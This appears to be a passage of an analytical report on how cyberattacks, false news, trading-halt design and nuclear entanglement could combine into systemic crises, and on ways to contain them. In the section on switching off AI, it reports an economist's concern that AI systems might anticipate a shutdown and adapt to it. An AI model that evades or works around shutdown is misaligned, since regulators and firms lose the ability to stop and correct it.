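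The weakest step in the argument is from impairment to actual harm. An impaired bank in this model has unusually low reserves, but it has not failed and could borrow from other banks or the Federal Reserve. The model also assumes that the attack succeeds, that nobody fixes the problem all day and that other banks keep paying the attacked bank, even though they would keep more of their cash if they stopped. However, an attacker could choose the day, and an attack on the worst day of the year would have had about 63% more impact than one on an average day. The model does not estimate how likely a successful attack is.

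A market crisis can make a cyberattack more damaging. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) estimates that an attack's impact would have been about 50% greater in late February and early March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, than in the rest of that year. Banks were making more payments, and the five largest handled a bigger share of them. The estimated impact began to fall in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve supplied banks with large amounts of cash.

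No cyberattack had caused a crisis across the US financial system when Eisenbach and colleagues published that paper. They cite a study by Kotidis and Schreft (2022) of a real but smaller attack, which disabled a US technology supplier for several days. Banks that used the supplier had trouble sending payments, so other banks received less, as the model predicts. The banks that received less drew on their reserves or borrowed, and the shortage spread no further.

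In November 2023, ransomware cut off the US brokerage arm of the Chinese bank ICBC from the systems that settle trades in US government debt, and it temporarily owed the bank BNY Mellon $9 billion. Its parent company supplied money, and a messenger reportedly carried settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. The Treasury market kept working. A manual fallback like this can save a single firm, but it would be hard to use for hundreds at once.

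### Why supervisors raised the alarm in 2026

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June. It announced the change on 7 July in *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*. According to its full warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), AI can now write exploits in minutes or hours, a task that used to take experts days or weeks.

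The ESRB is most concerned about attacks that hit many institutions at once, for example through a shared supplier or widely used open-source software. It expects AI to strengthen defences too, but only gradually over the next few years. The "severe" rating reflects officials' judgement, not a measured probability, and the warning gives no example of an AI-driven attack disrupting the financial system.

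On the same day, the ECB wrote to the chief executives of the large banks it supervises. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. The suggested measures include practising for very fast attacks and cloud outages, and dividing networks into segments on the assumption that attackers will get past the outer defences. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of existing risks rather than introducing entirely new ones.

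In Britain, the concern is increasingly about suppliers. The Bank of England's November warning about common providers also covered outages, because such dependencies "can intensify disruption". *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) describes a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that mattered most to financial firms, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of suppliers' AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves.

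These figures measure reliance on outside suppliers in general. That reliance is less dangerous if firms use different suppliers, but in cloud computing many firms use the same few. The Treasury has designated parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical to the financial system, which places them under the regulators' oversight.

A shared supplier can also cause an outage by shutting down to protect itself. UK Finance, which represents British banks, notes that a precautionary shutdown of a common service could disrupt several firms at once. In March 2020, the payments software company Finastra disconnected its servers in response to an apparent ransomware attack. This contained the attack but left some of its customers without payment services.

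### How false news moves prices

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Share prices fell by about 1% within minutes. The news agency and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen.

Ten years later, a fabricated image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on the same platform, where accounts that looked trustworthy shared it. The market hardly reacted, and the local fire department soon confirmed that there had been no explosion.

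A false report caused a much larger swing on 7 April 2025, without a hack or AI. US shares had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs. Social media accounts then reported that his economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. Hassett had not said this in the television interview that apparently inspired the report. The financial news channel CNBC showed the claim on screen, Reuters repeated it, and prices soared until the White House called it "fake news".

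| False report | Approximate price move | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| White House explosions, April 2013 | Dow fell 1% | A few minutes |
| Pentagon explosion, May 2023 | S&P 500 fell 0.3% at most | A few minutes |
| Tariff pause, April 2025 | S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion in ten minutes | Most of the gain within the next half hour |

The 2025 case is the best documented of the three, because the news organisations explained how they came to publish the claim. It also suggests that the state of the market matters more than the quality of the fake. Investors were desperate for news about tariffs, and a pause was plausible. Trump announced one for most countries two days later. The convincing picture in 2023 appeared on a calm morning and moved prices far less than a single line of text did in 2025.

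All three price moves reversed because someone could check the claim quickly. People near the Pentagon, for example, could see that it was not on fire. A false story about a bank's finances is harder to disprove, and it can come true if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. In May 2019 false rumours on WhatsApp led Metro Bank customers to queue at London branches to empty their safe deposit boxes. The bank survived, but those customers could have moved their deposits online much faster than they could empty a box.

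AI could make false stories easier to produce and harder to check, for instance by inventing several witnesses who appear independent. It could also make markets more sensitive to such stories, as the experiment with LLM traders and unanimous false commentary suggests. The weakest step in this chain is the one from a brief price swing to lasting damage. A trader who sold at the bottom in 2013 lost money permanently, but no bank or major broker failed in any of the three cases in the table.

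### How an intrusion could look like preparation for a nuclear strike

Some military systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. US early-warning satellites, for example, can detect both conventional and nuclear missiles. Security researchers call this overlap "entanglement". In a Carnegie Endowment report, the term also covers nuclear and conventional forces based together, missiles that can carry either type of warhead, and conventional threats to nuclear weapons or their command systems.

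Such overlap gives an enemy a reason to attack part of a nuclear command system during a conventional war. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) examined how this could lead to nuclear war even if neither side intended it. Suppose China disabled American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past US defences. American leaders might think China was trying to blind them before a nuclear attack, a mistake Acton calls "misinterpreted warning".

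American leaders could also feel pressure to act even if they understood the attack correctly. They might be counting on the same satellites to help intercept missiles or find launchers, which would limit the damage from a later nuclear war. If they expected to lose those satellites, they might act while they could still use them. *Escalation through Entanglement* calls this the "damage-limitation window". A third danger, which Schelling described, is that each side fears the other will strike first.

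A cyber intrusion may be even harder to interpret than an attack on a satellite. Hackers who break into a command network to read messages may be able to use the same access to block them later. Defenders might find the intruders' software without knowing what it is for, how far it has spread, or whether they can still trust what their screens show.

An intrusion into the warning network should worry a government more if it already thought a nuclear strike was likely. Suppose an enemy planning a strike would break into the network 80% of the time, and an enemy with no such plan would do so 20% of the time, to spy or to prepare for a conventional war. If leaders put the chance of a planned strike at 1% beforehand, discovering the intrusion should raise it to about 4%. If they already put it at 10% because of a crisis, it should rise to about 31%. In the earlier example of a first strike, striking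 first became the better choice at 60%, or at 20% if the strike could destroy nearly all the enemy's weapons. At 31%, striking first would be the better choice only in the second case.

Uncertainty about who the intruder is should make leaders less suspicious of their main enemy. If there is also a 20% chance that someone else would have broken in anyway, the 31% falls to about 21%. But leaders may not adjust for this in a crisis. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into unclassified US military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and another in Israel.

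Investigators can take far longer to identify a skilled attacker that conceals its role. The US and British governments publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack almost eight months after it began. A third country could also imitate one side's methods to try to start a conflict.

The weakest step is from suspicion to a nuclear launch. Nobody has publicly documented a cyberattack that led a state to raise the alert level of its nuclear forces. Leaders who believed an enemy was preparing to strike could still look for other signs, such as missile launches, and could wait if their submarines were safe. In a 2021 brief for the Atlantic Council, Kroenig and Massa question whether entanglement is as dangerous as its critics believe.

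History gives some support to both sides. Acton said in an interview for *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* (Brown) that nuclear and conventional forces were "largely distinct" during the Cold War. That is truer of long-range missiles than of aircraft, since many bombers could carry either kind of weapon. Those bombers never set off a nuclear war by mistake, but nuclear powers have rarely fought each other directly, so there have been few occasions for such a mistake. In *Entanglement*, the Russian specialists Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov argue that officials underestimate the risk because they expect any escalation to be deliberate.

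### Could one failure run through all three fields?

The hacked message of 2013 is a real example of a short chain, in which a cyberattack spread false news and share prices fell. A chain that also reaches nuclear forces is still hypothetical. It might begin with an attack that stops payments at several large banks during a dispute between two nuclear powers. Markets would fall and false reports would spread. One government would blame the other and retaliate against its military networks, and the other would then find intruders in its warning system.

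Any of these steps might not happen. Suppose that, after a successful first attack, there is a 20% chance that the payment problem grows into a financial crisis, a 10% chance that the government then retaliates against military networks, and a 5% chance that the other side mistakes this for preparation for a nuclear strike. The chance of all three happening is then one in 1,000. These figures are invented, and even the last step would not necessarily lead to a launch.

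Multiplying such figures can understate the danger, because one international crisis could make every step more likely. If the probabilities rose to 50%, 40% and 25%, the result would be 5%, or 50 times as high. Baker and Lee (2026) provide some evidence for such a common cause in *Systemic Cyber Risk*. They built an index of the US financial system's vulnerability to cyberattacks and found that international tension significantly drives the part that reflects hostile activity.

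Markets, cyber systems and deterrence all came under strain in February 2022. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Moscow's main share index fell by about a third that day, and three days later President Vladimir Putin publicly ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a higher level of alert. The invasion was behind all three events, and the cyberattack did not cause the market crash or Putin's order. A shared cause like this seems more likely than a chain that starts with a computer failure.

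Several buffers would slow a chain of this kind. Banks' reserves can absorb missing payments for a time, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes euro area banks' liquidity buffers as ample. Payments can also be settled late. When a software defect interrupted New Zealand's settlement system, staff fixed it within three hours and then processed all the delayed transactions, according to interest.co.nz.

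Delay is more dangerous when prices are moving quickly. Oakes said in a Bank of England speech that an outage could cause firms to miss margin calls, which are demands for more collateral after a price move. A bank can usually explain a payment that arrives three hours late on a quiet day, but during a crash the firm waiting for it might have to default on its own payments, as nearly happened to brokers in 1987.

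A bank with enough reserves can cover a sudden shortage as well as a gradual one, so a faster attack does not make this buffer less useful. But manual fallback and diplomacy need time, and AI could leave people less of it by spreading an attack sooner or by producing false evidence about who was responsible.

Direct contact between governments is probably the least tested buffer. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the communications link between their nuclear risk reduction centres for cyber incidents too. The US government used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the presidential election, but there is no publicly known case of the link clearing up a mistaken accusation. A government accused of a cyberattack during a crisis would deny it even if guilty, so an innocent government would need to offer evidence that the other side could check.

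## What can stop a failure once it has started?

An exchange can halt all trading within a second, and a company can disconnect an infected office from its network, but nobody can order two rival armies to pause. Many measures for stopping a failure can also make it worse. For example, traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. The most dependable measures limit how far a failure can spread before anyone recognises it.

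### Trading halts in the United States

US exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The two shorter halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

The exchanges have changed these limits several times. The rule first stopped trading on 27 October 1997, when the Dow had fallen only 4.5%. Trading resumed after half an hour, but within 24 minutes prices fell to the next limit, at about 7%, and the market closed early. The exchanges then raised the limits to 10%, 20% and 30%. In the flash crash of 2010, the Dow fell about 9% without reaching the 10% limit, so the exchanges lowered the limits in 2012.

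The current limits first stopped trading in March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Exchanges and trading firms reviewed these four days in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) and concluded that the halts had calmed the market. But the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the rules permanent, calls the evidence on volatility inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare them with. Prices also usually swing most just after the opening and then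 settle without a halt.

The SEC found that the halts worked mechanically and caused no apparent harm. All S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The halts gave people time to check prices and find money, though the market fell further after each one. Since October 2020, futures have resumed trading five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a recent price to go by.

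A separate rule, the "limit up, limit down" (LULD) Plan, covers individual shares. It forbids trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $40 cannot trade below $38. If orders stay stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The rule would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture during the flash crash.

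Too many of these pauses can cause problems. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300, many of them in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders struggled to work out what a fund was worth while some of its shares were not trading, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

### Does a nearby halt speed up selling?

The prospect of a trading halt can set off a feedback loop of selling that economists call the magnet effect. Suppose an investor has to raise cash by this evening and the market is down 6%. If trading might halt at 7%, selling now is safer than waiting for a better price. Each such sale brings the halt closer and gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell quickly.

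*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a theoretical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, volatility rises sharply as prices approach the limit at which trading halts. The breaker also generally lowers the overall level of prices, according to MIT Sloan.

The best-known real case is China's circuit breaker of January 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit at 1:33, a few minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, so the market traded for about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said it had amplified volatility, according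 to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues present evidence that the rule itself sped up the fall. They found 13 sudden jumps in the price of CSI 300 futures in 2,700 minutes over the ten trading days before the rule, and 10 in 624 minutes over the four days under it, more than three times the earlier rate. Jumps became more likely as the index approached the limit, which did not happen during a similar fall before the rule existed. However, ordinary volatility did not rise near the limit, and neither did the chance that the next price move would be downward.

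Ten jumps are a small sample, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. Jian and colleagues write that there was no major economic news in those days, but *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (Monash Lens, 2017) describes another reason for investors to sell. A ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end, and some analysts expected more than 1 trillion yuan of shares to come onto the market.

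The Chinese limits were also poorly chosen. Halts were likely to be frequent, because the CSI 300 had moved at least 5% from its previous close in 33 separate periods in 2015. The S&P 500, by contrast, fell 7% within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. The second Chinese limit was only two percentage points beyond the first and closed the market for the day, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell at once. The MWCB Working Group suspects that limits set too close together also added to the selling in October 1997.

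The evidence from the American halts in 2020 is mixed. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect, though its members are the exchanges that run the halts. Chen and colleagues, however, say their data support their model. An advisory group had suggested raising the 7% limit to 10% because of what happened in China, but the SEC left it unchanged.

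The magnet effect is probably real but depends on the circuit breaker's design. It should be strongest when prices are close to the next limit and hitting it would lock sellers in overnight. The theoretical study *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests basing halts on volatility instead of a fixed price level, which weakens the effect in its model.

None of these studies involved AI agents. Agents might estimate the chance of a halt more precisely than people do. If they used similar models, they might all start selling at the same distance from the limit. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the interaction between fast AI systems and circuit breakers could amplify a disruption.

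### Switching off the AI

In her June 2026 speech, the Bank of England's Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The economist Jon Danielsson argues in *AI and financial stability* (2025) that a circuit breaker can suspend trading, but AI systems "cannot simply be turned off" because firms may depend on them to function. A shutdown could then cause more disruption than the fault, especially if AI systems at several institutions interact. Danielsson adds that an AI system might anticipate the shutdown and adapt to it.

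The objection is much stronger against switching off models than against stopping their orders. Breeden's switch would act on trading. If an exchange refuses an agent's orders, the same AI system can still calculate the firm's risks, monitor its cash and answer its customers. Blocking new orders would have been enough to stop Knight Capital's faulty trading in 2012.

A switch that stops orders can still do harm. It may leave a firm halfway through a hedge, having bought one asset but not yet sold the other that protects it from a loss. If the switch stops every AI trader at once, it may also remove most of the buyers, as happened when trading firms withdrew in 2010. A better switch would let agents cancel orders and reduce their positions but not add to them. Firms would also have to practise working without their agents, since a fallback that nobody has used for years may not work.

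Danielsson's objection may become stronger over time. A Cambridge survey reported by Seers found that 52% of finance firms were already using agentic AI, though mostly for low-risk tasks in trading. According to Insurance Journal, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April that firms had not yet deployed such tools in ways that threatened the whole system. Regulators can therefore still test a switch while a failed test would do little damage.

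Breeden also asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. The model is Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022, in which banks run a shared network of branches that stay open during power cuts. Alternatively, each important firm could have a completely separate backup system or be able to rebuild its core systems quickly from empty machines.

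Having one bank take over another's functions works best when the failure affects only one bank. If both banks use the same flawed software, the second bank may fail too, and even a healthy bank could be overwhelmed if its number of customers doubled within an hour. A backup that continuously copies data from the main system can also copy the damage. The backup needs different software or an older, protected copy of the data, and both cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

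Stress tests can reveal such weaknesses beforehand, though they cannot stop a failure. The Bank of England has begun to test how banks, insurers and funds react to one another, instead of testing each alone. AI turmoil is one option for the next exercise, but Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank had not decided by October.

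### Central-bank help that starts by itself

A halt stops people from selling, while a central bank can remove their reason to sell by lending money or buying assets. It usually decides when to do this during the crisis and keeps its plans vague, so that banks do not take bigger risks expecting a rescue. In 1987 the Federal Reserve had a night to prepare its promise of cash, but it might have only minutes in a crisis driven by AI agents.

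In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann propose central bank facilities with rules fixed in advance. The central bank would start lending or buying assets as soon as prices fell by a stated amount or another measure of stress passed its limit.

The fund that Anand and colleagues simulated shows how such a promise could work. Redemptions hurt the investors who stayed because the fund had to sell assets at a discount. If a central bank promised to buy those assets at full value, staying in a fund with a strength of 0.6 would pay 1.20 whatever the other investors did, while redeeming would pay 1. No investor would then have a reason to run, and the central bank might never have to buy anything.

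The promise would not save a weak fund. At a strength of 0.4, staying would pay only 0.80 even without a discount, so investors would still leave, and the central bank would have bought assets that lose value. An automatic rule has to distinguish weak funds from stronger ones within minutes, a task officials often struggle to complete in days.

Danielsson argues that a public trigger would also discourage AI systems from coordinating on strategies that pay off only if prices fall below it. But when prices are just above the trigger, traders might push them down to it in order to sell to the central bank. Danielsson acknowledges that a badly designed facility would invite this kind of gaming. A short dip could also set off the facility needlessly. In the flash crash, prices recovered before any bank needed a loan.

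Still, the proposal has an advantage over a halt, which gives investors a reason to sell before it begins. If they expect a promise to buy instead, they have a reason to wait. The proposal's biggest practical weakness is that it depends on payments getting through. A cyberattack on payment systems could stop them, as Danielsson points out, so the facility needs a backup route.

### Keeping a cyber failure small

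Dividing a network into separate segments limits how many machines a worm can reach. Suppose a company splits 10,000 machines into 20 equal segments, and a worm in one segment has a 2% chance of getting into each of the others. From the first segment it spreads to an average of 0.38 others, a loop gain well below 1, and it infects about 800 machines on average. If the chance is 10%, the gain is 1.9 and the worm will often reach most of the machines. Separation therefore has to be fairly strict before it helps much, and a single administrator password that works everywhere can defeat it. NotPetya spread partly through stolen passwords, and WPP's losses were limited because its systems were only loosely connected.

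Automatic systems can disconnect machines faster than any engineer can, but they can also disconnect healthy ones, as Amazon's health checks did in October 2025. Amazon decided to cap how many machines can be disconnected this way. The cap protects against that mistake, but a real attack might affect more machines than the cap allows the system to disconnect.

Switching to manual work kept most of Maersk's shipping moving in 2017 and helped ICBC's US brokerage settle its trades in 2023. This requires staff who know the work and records they can read without the failed system. A company that replaces those staff with AI agents loses some of this protection, even if the agents rarely fail. The only convincing test of whether a company can still work manually is to switch the agents off for a few hours on an ordinary day and see which work stops.

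Using several suppliers helps only if each can do the whole job. Suppose two suppliers each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given week, and the outages are independent. If either supplier can take over from the other, the chance that the service fails is 0.01%. If the company needs both, perhaps one for identity checks and the other for payments, the chance rises to about 2%. The outages are not independent if both suppliers rent computers in the same data centre, because a failure there could stop both. More suppliers also means more software to repair and more possible ways for attackers to get in.

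### Patching fast and releasing slowly

Breeden wants financial firms to install security fixes quickly, but also cites the faulty CrowdStrike update as an example of the disruption a fix can cause. Installing fixes quickly conflicts with avoiding such disruption only when the risk of an attack before the fix is installed is high enough.

Suppose a company with 10,000 machines receives an urgent fix. The fix has a 1 in 200 chance of crashing every machine that installs it, and a crash would be obvious within minutes. Attackers break into 0.1% of the machines without the fix each day, and a break-in does ten times as much damage as a crash. The company can install the fix everywhere at once, or try it on 1% of its machines first. The table shows the expected damage, counted in crashed machines. The last column assumes that AI makes the attackers ten times as successful.

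| Method | Cost if attackers break into 0.1% a day | Cost if attackers break into 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| All machines at once | 50 | 50 |
| 1% first, the rest after one hour | 5 | 42 |
| 1% first, the rest after four hours | 17 | 166 |
| 1% first, the rest after two weeks | About 1,400 | About 13,000 |

Two weeks is far too long in both cases. A four-hour trial is worthwhile against the slower attackers, but against the faster ones the company has to shorten it to about an hour. The conflict is therefore smaller than it looks, because a short test is still worthwhile even though AI attackers make long delays much more harmful. AI tools that examine the first machines for problems could make that test more useful.

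A short trial catches only faults that appear quickly. The defect behind part of Microsoft's outage in November 2026 had been hidden in an earlier network fix. The first machines to get a fix also have to resemble the rest, since a fix that works on office laptops may still crash a payment server. For systems like payment servers, blocking the route that attackers use while testing continues can be safer, if little else depends on that route.

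The software's maker faces a harder choice than a single company does, because attackers can study the fix as soon as some customers have it and then target those still waiting. Staging the release over several hours is easy to justify, but staging it over weeks would protect the first customers and leave the last ones exposed for that long.

### Brakes between nuclear rivals

Past false alarms show that independent sensors have the best record of stopping failures in deterrence. If AI combines their readings, each command post should keep some direct access to the original data, as the Pentagon did in 1979.

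Forces that can survive a first strike give a government more time to decide than checking warnings faster could. Submarines are one such force, but a submarine near a rival's coast shortens the rival's warning time, so it may lead the rival to act hastily while encouraging its owner to wait. Keeping submarines far from the rival's coast would reduce this problem, though the rival could not easily verify that they were staying away.

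Hotlines are designed for crises that last hours. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one long message from the Soviet leader took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The two governments set up a direct text link the following year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the US ship Liberty, President Johnson used the link to prevent a misunderstanding, telling Moscow that American aircraft heading for the area were going only to investigate.

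A hotline is less useful once a warning system reports missiles in flight, because officials would have to write, translate, send and answer a message within a few minutes. The other side may also refuse to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon. Advance notice avoids both problems. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to announce ballistic missile tests at least 24 hours ahead. But the notice still has to reach the radar crews, which it failed to do before Norway's 1995 rocket launch.

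Governments have also begun to make promises about AI. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden left office two months later, and neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement or made it a formal agreement since. It therefore remains a political promise, with no inspections and no definition of human control.

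The statement covers the decision to launch but not the information used to make it, which the US promise of 2022 also covered. It does not bind Russia or any other nuclear power, and it leaves out conventional and cyber attacks on nuclear command systems, which could create the pressure to launch.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text. The governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

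The decision sets no limits for now, while the Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work in October 2027. The conference deals with conventional weapons, so the rules would not cover a nuclear launch. They may also leave out AI that only suggests targets for a person to approve, which is how armed forces mostly use AI today. Rules for individual weapons might not prevent a flash war, which arises from how two sides' weapons react to each other.

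### When human approval helps

People in all three fields most readily propose human approval as a way to stop a failure. Breeden considers it unrealistic to require approval for every action an AI agent takes. Danielsson goes further and doubts any firm's promise to "always have a human in the loop", because the firm will be tempted to drop the person if AI saves enough money.

Having people review every action is impractical when actions are small and frequent. Reviewing each of Knight Capital's 4 million trades for 30 seconds would have taken about 44,000 people working for the 45 minutes the failure lasted. One person could have approved a limit on the company's total position in a few minutes, before anything went wrong. In fast systems, human judgement is most useful for setting limits beforehand and deciding when it is safe to restart.

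Human approval adds real judgement when the decision is rare and hard to reverse, and when the person has evidence from outside the system that needs the approval. The officers who dismissed the false alarms met these conditions. They had other sensors, some knowledge of how an attack would look, and a few minutes to think. The person must also be free to refuse without fearing a reprimand, a fear the Russian radar crews had in 1995.

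If a failure moves too fast for people to respond, slowing it may be better than automating the whole response. Early in the Slammer worm's spread, each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second. If every machine had been limited to 10 new addresses a second, which is more than most ordinary machines need, the number of infected machines would have taken almost an hour to double instead of 8.5 seconds. The engineers who blocked the worm's traffic within an hour would then have saved nearly all the vulnerable machines.

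Slowing a system works best when the delay applies to everyone. An exchange can impose a pause on all its traders, but a trader who pauses alone may only get a worse price. However, a government with secure submarines can slow its own nuclear decisions without its rival's consent. With autonomous conventional weapons, a side that waits alone may lose the battle, so a delay before weapons return fire would probably have to be part of an agreement. The experts in Geneva could include such a delay in their text, although neither side could easily check the other's software.
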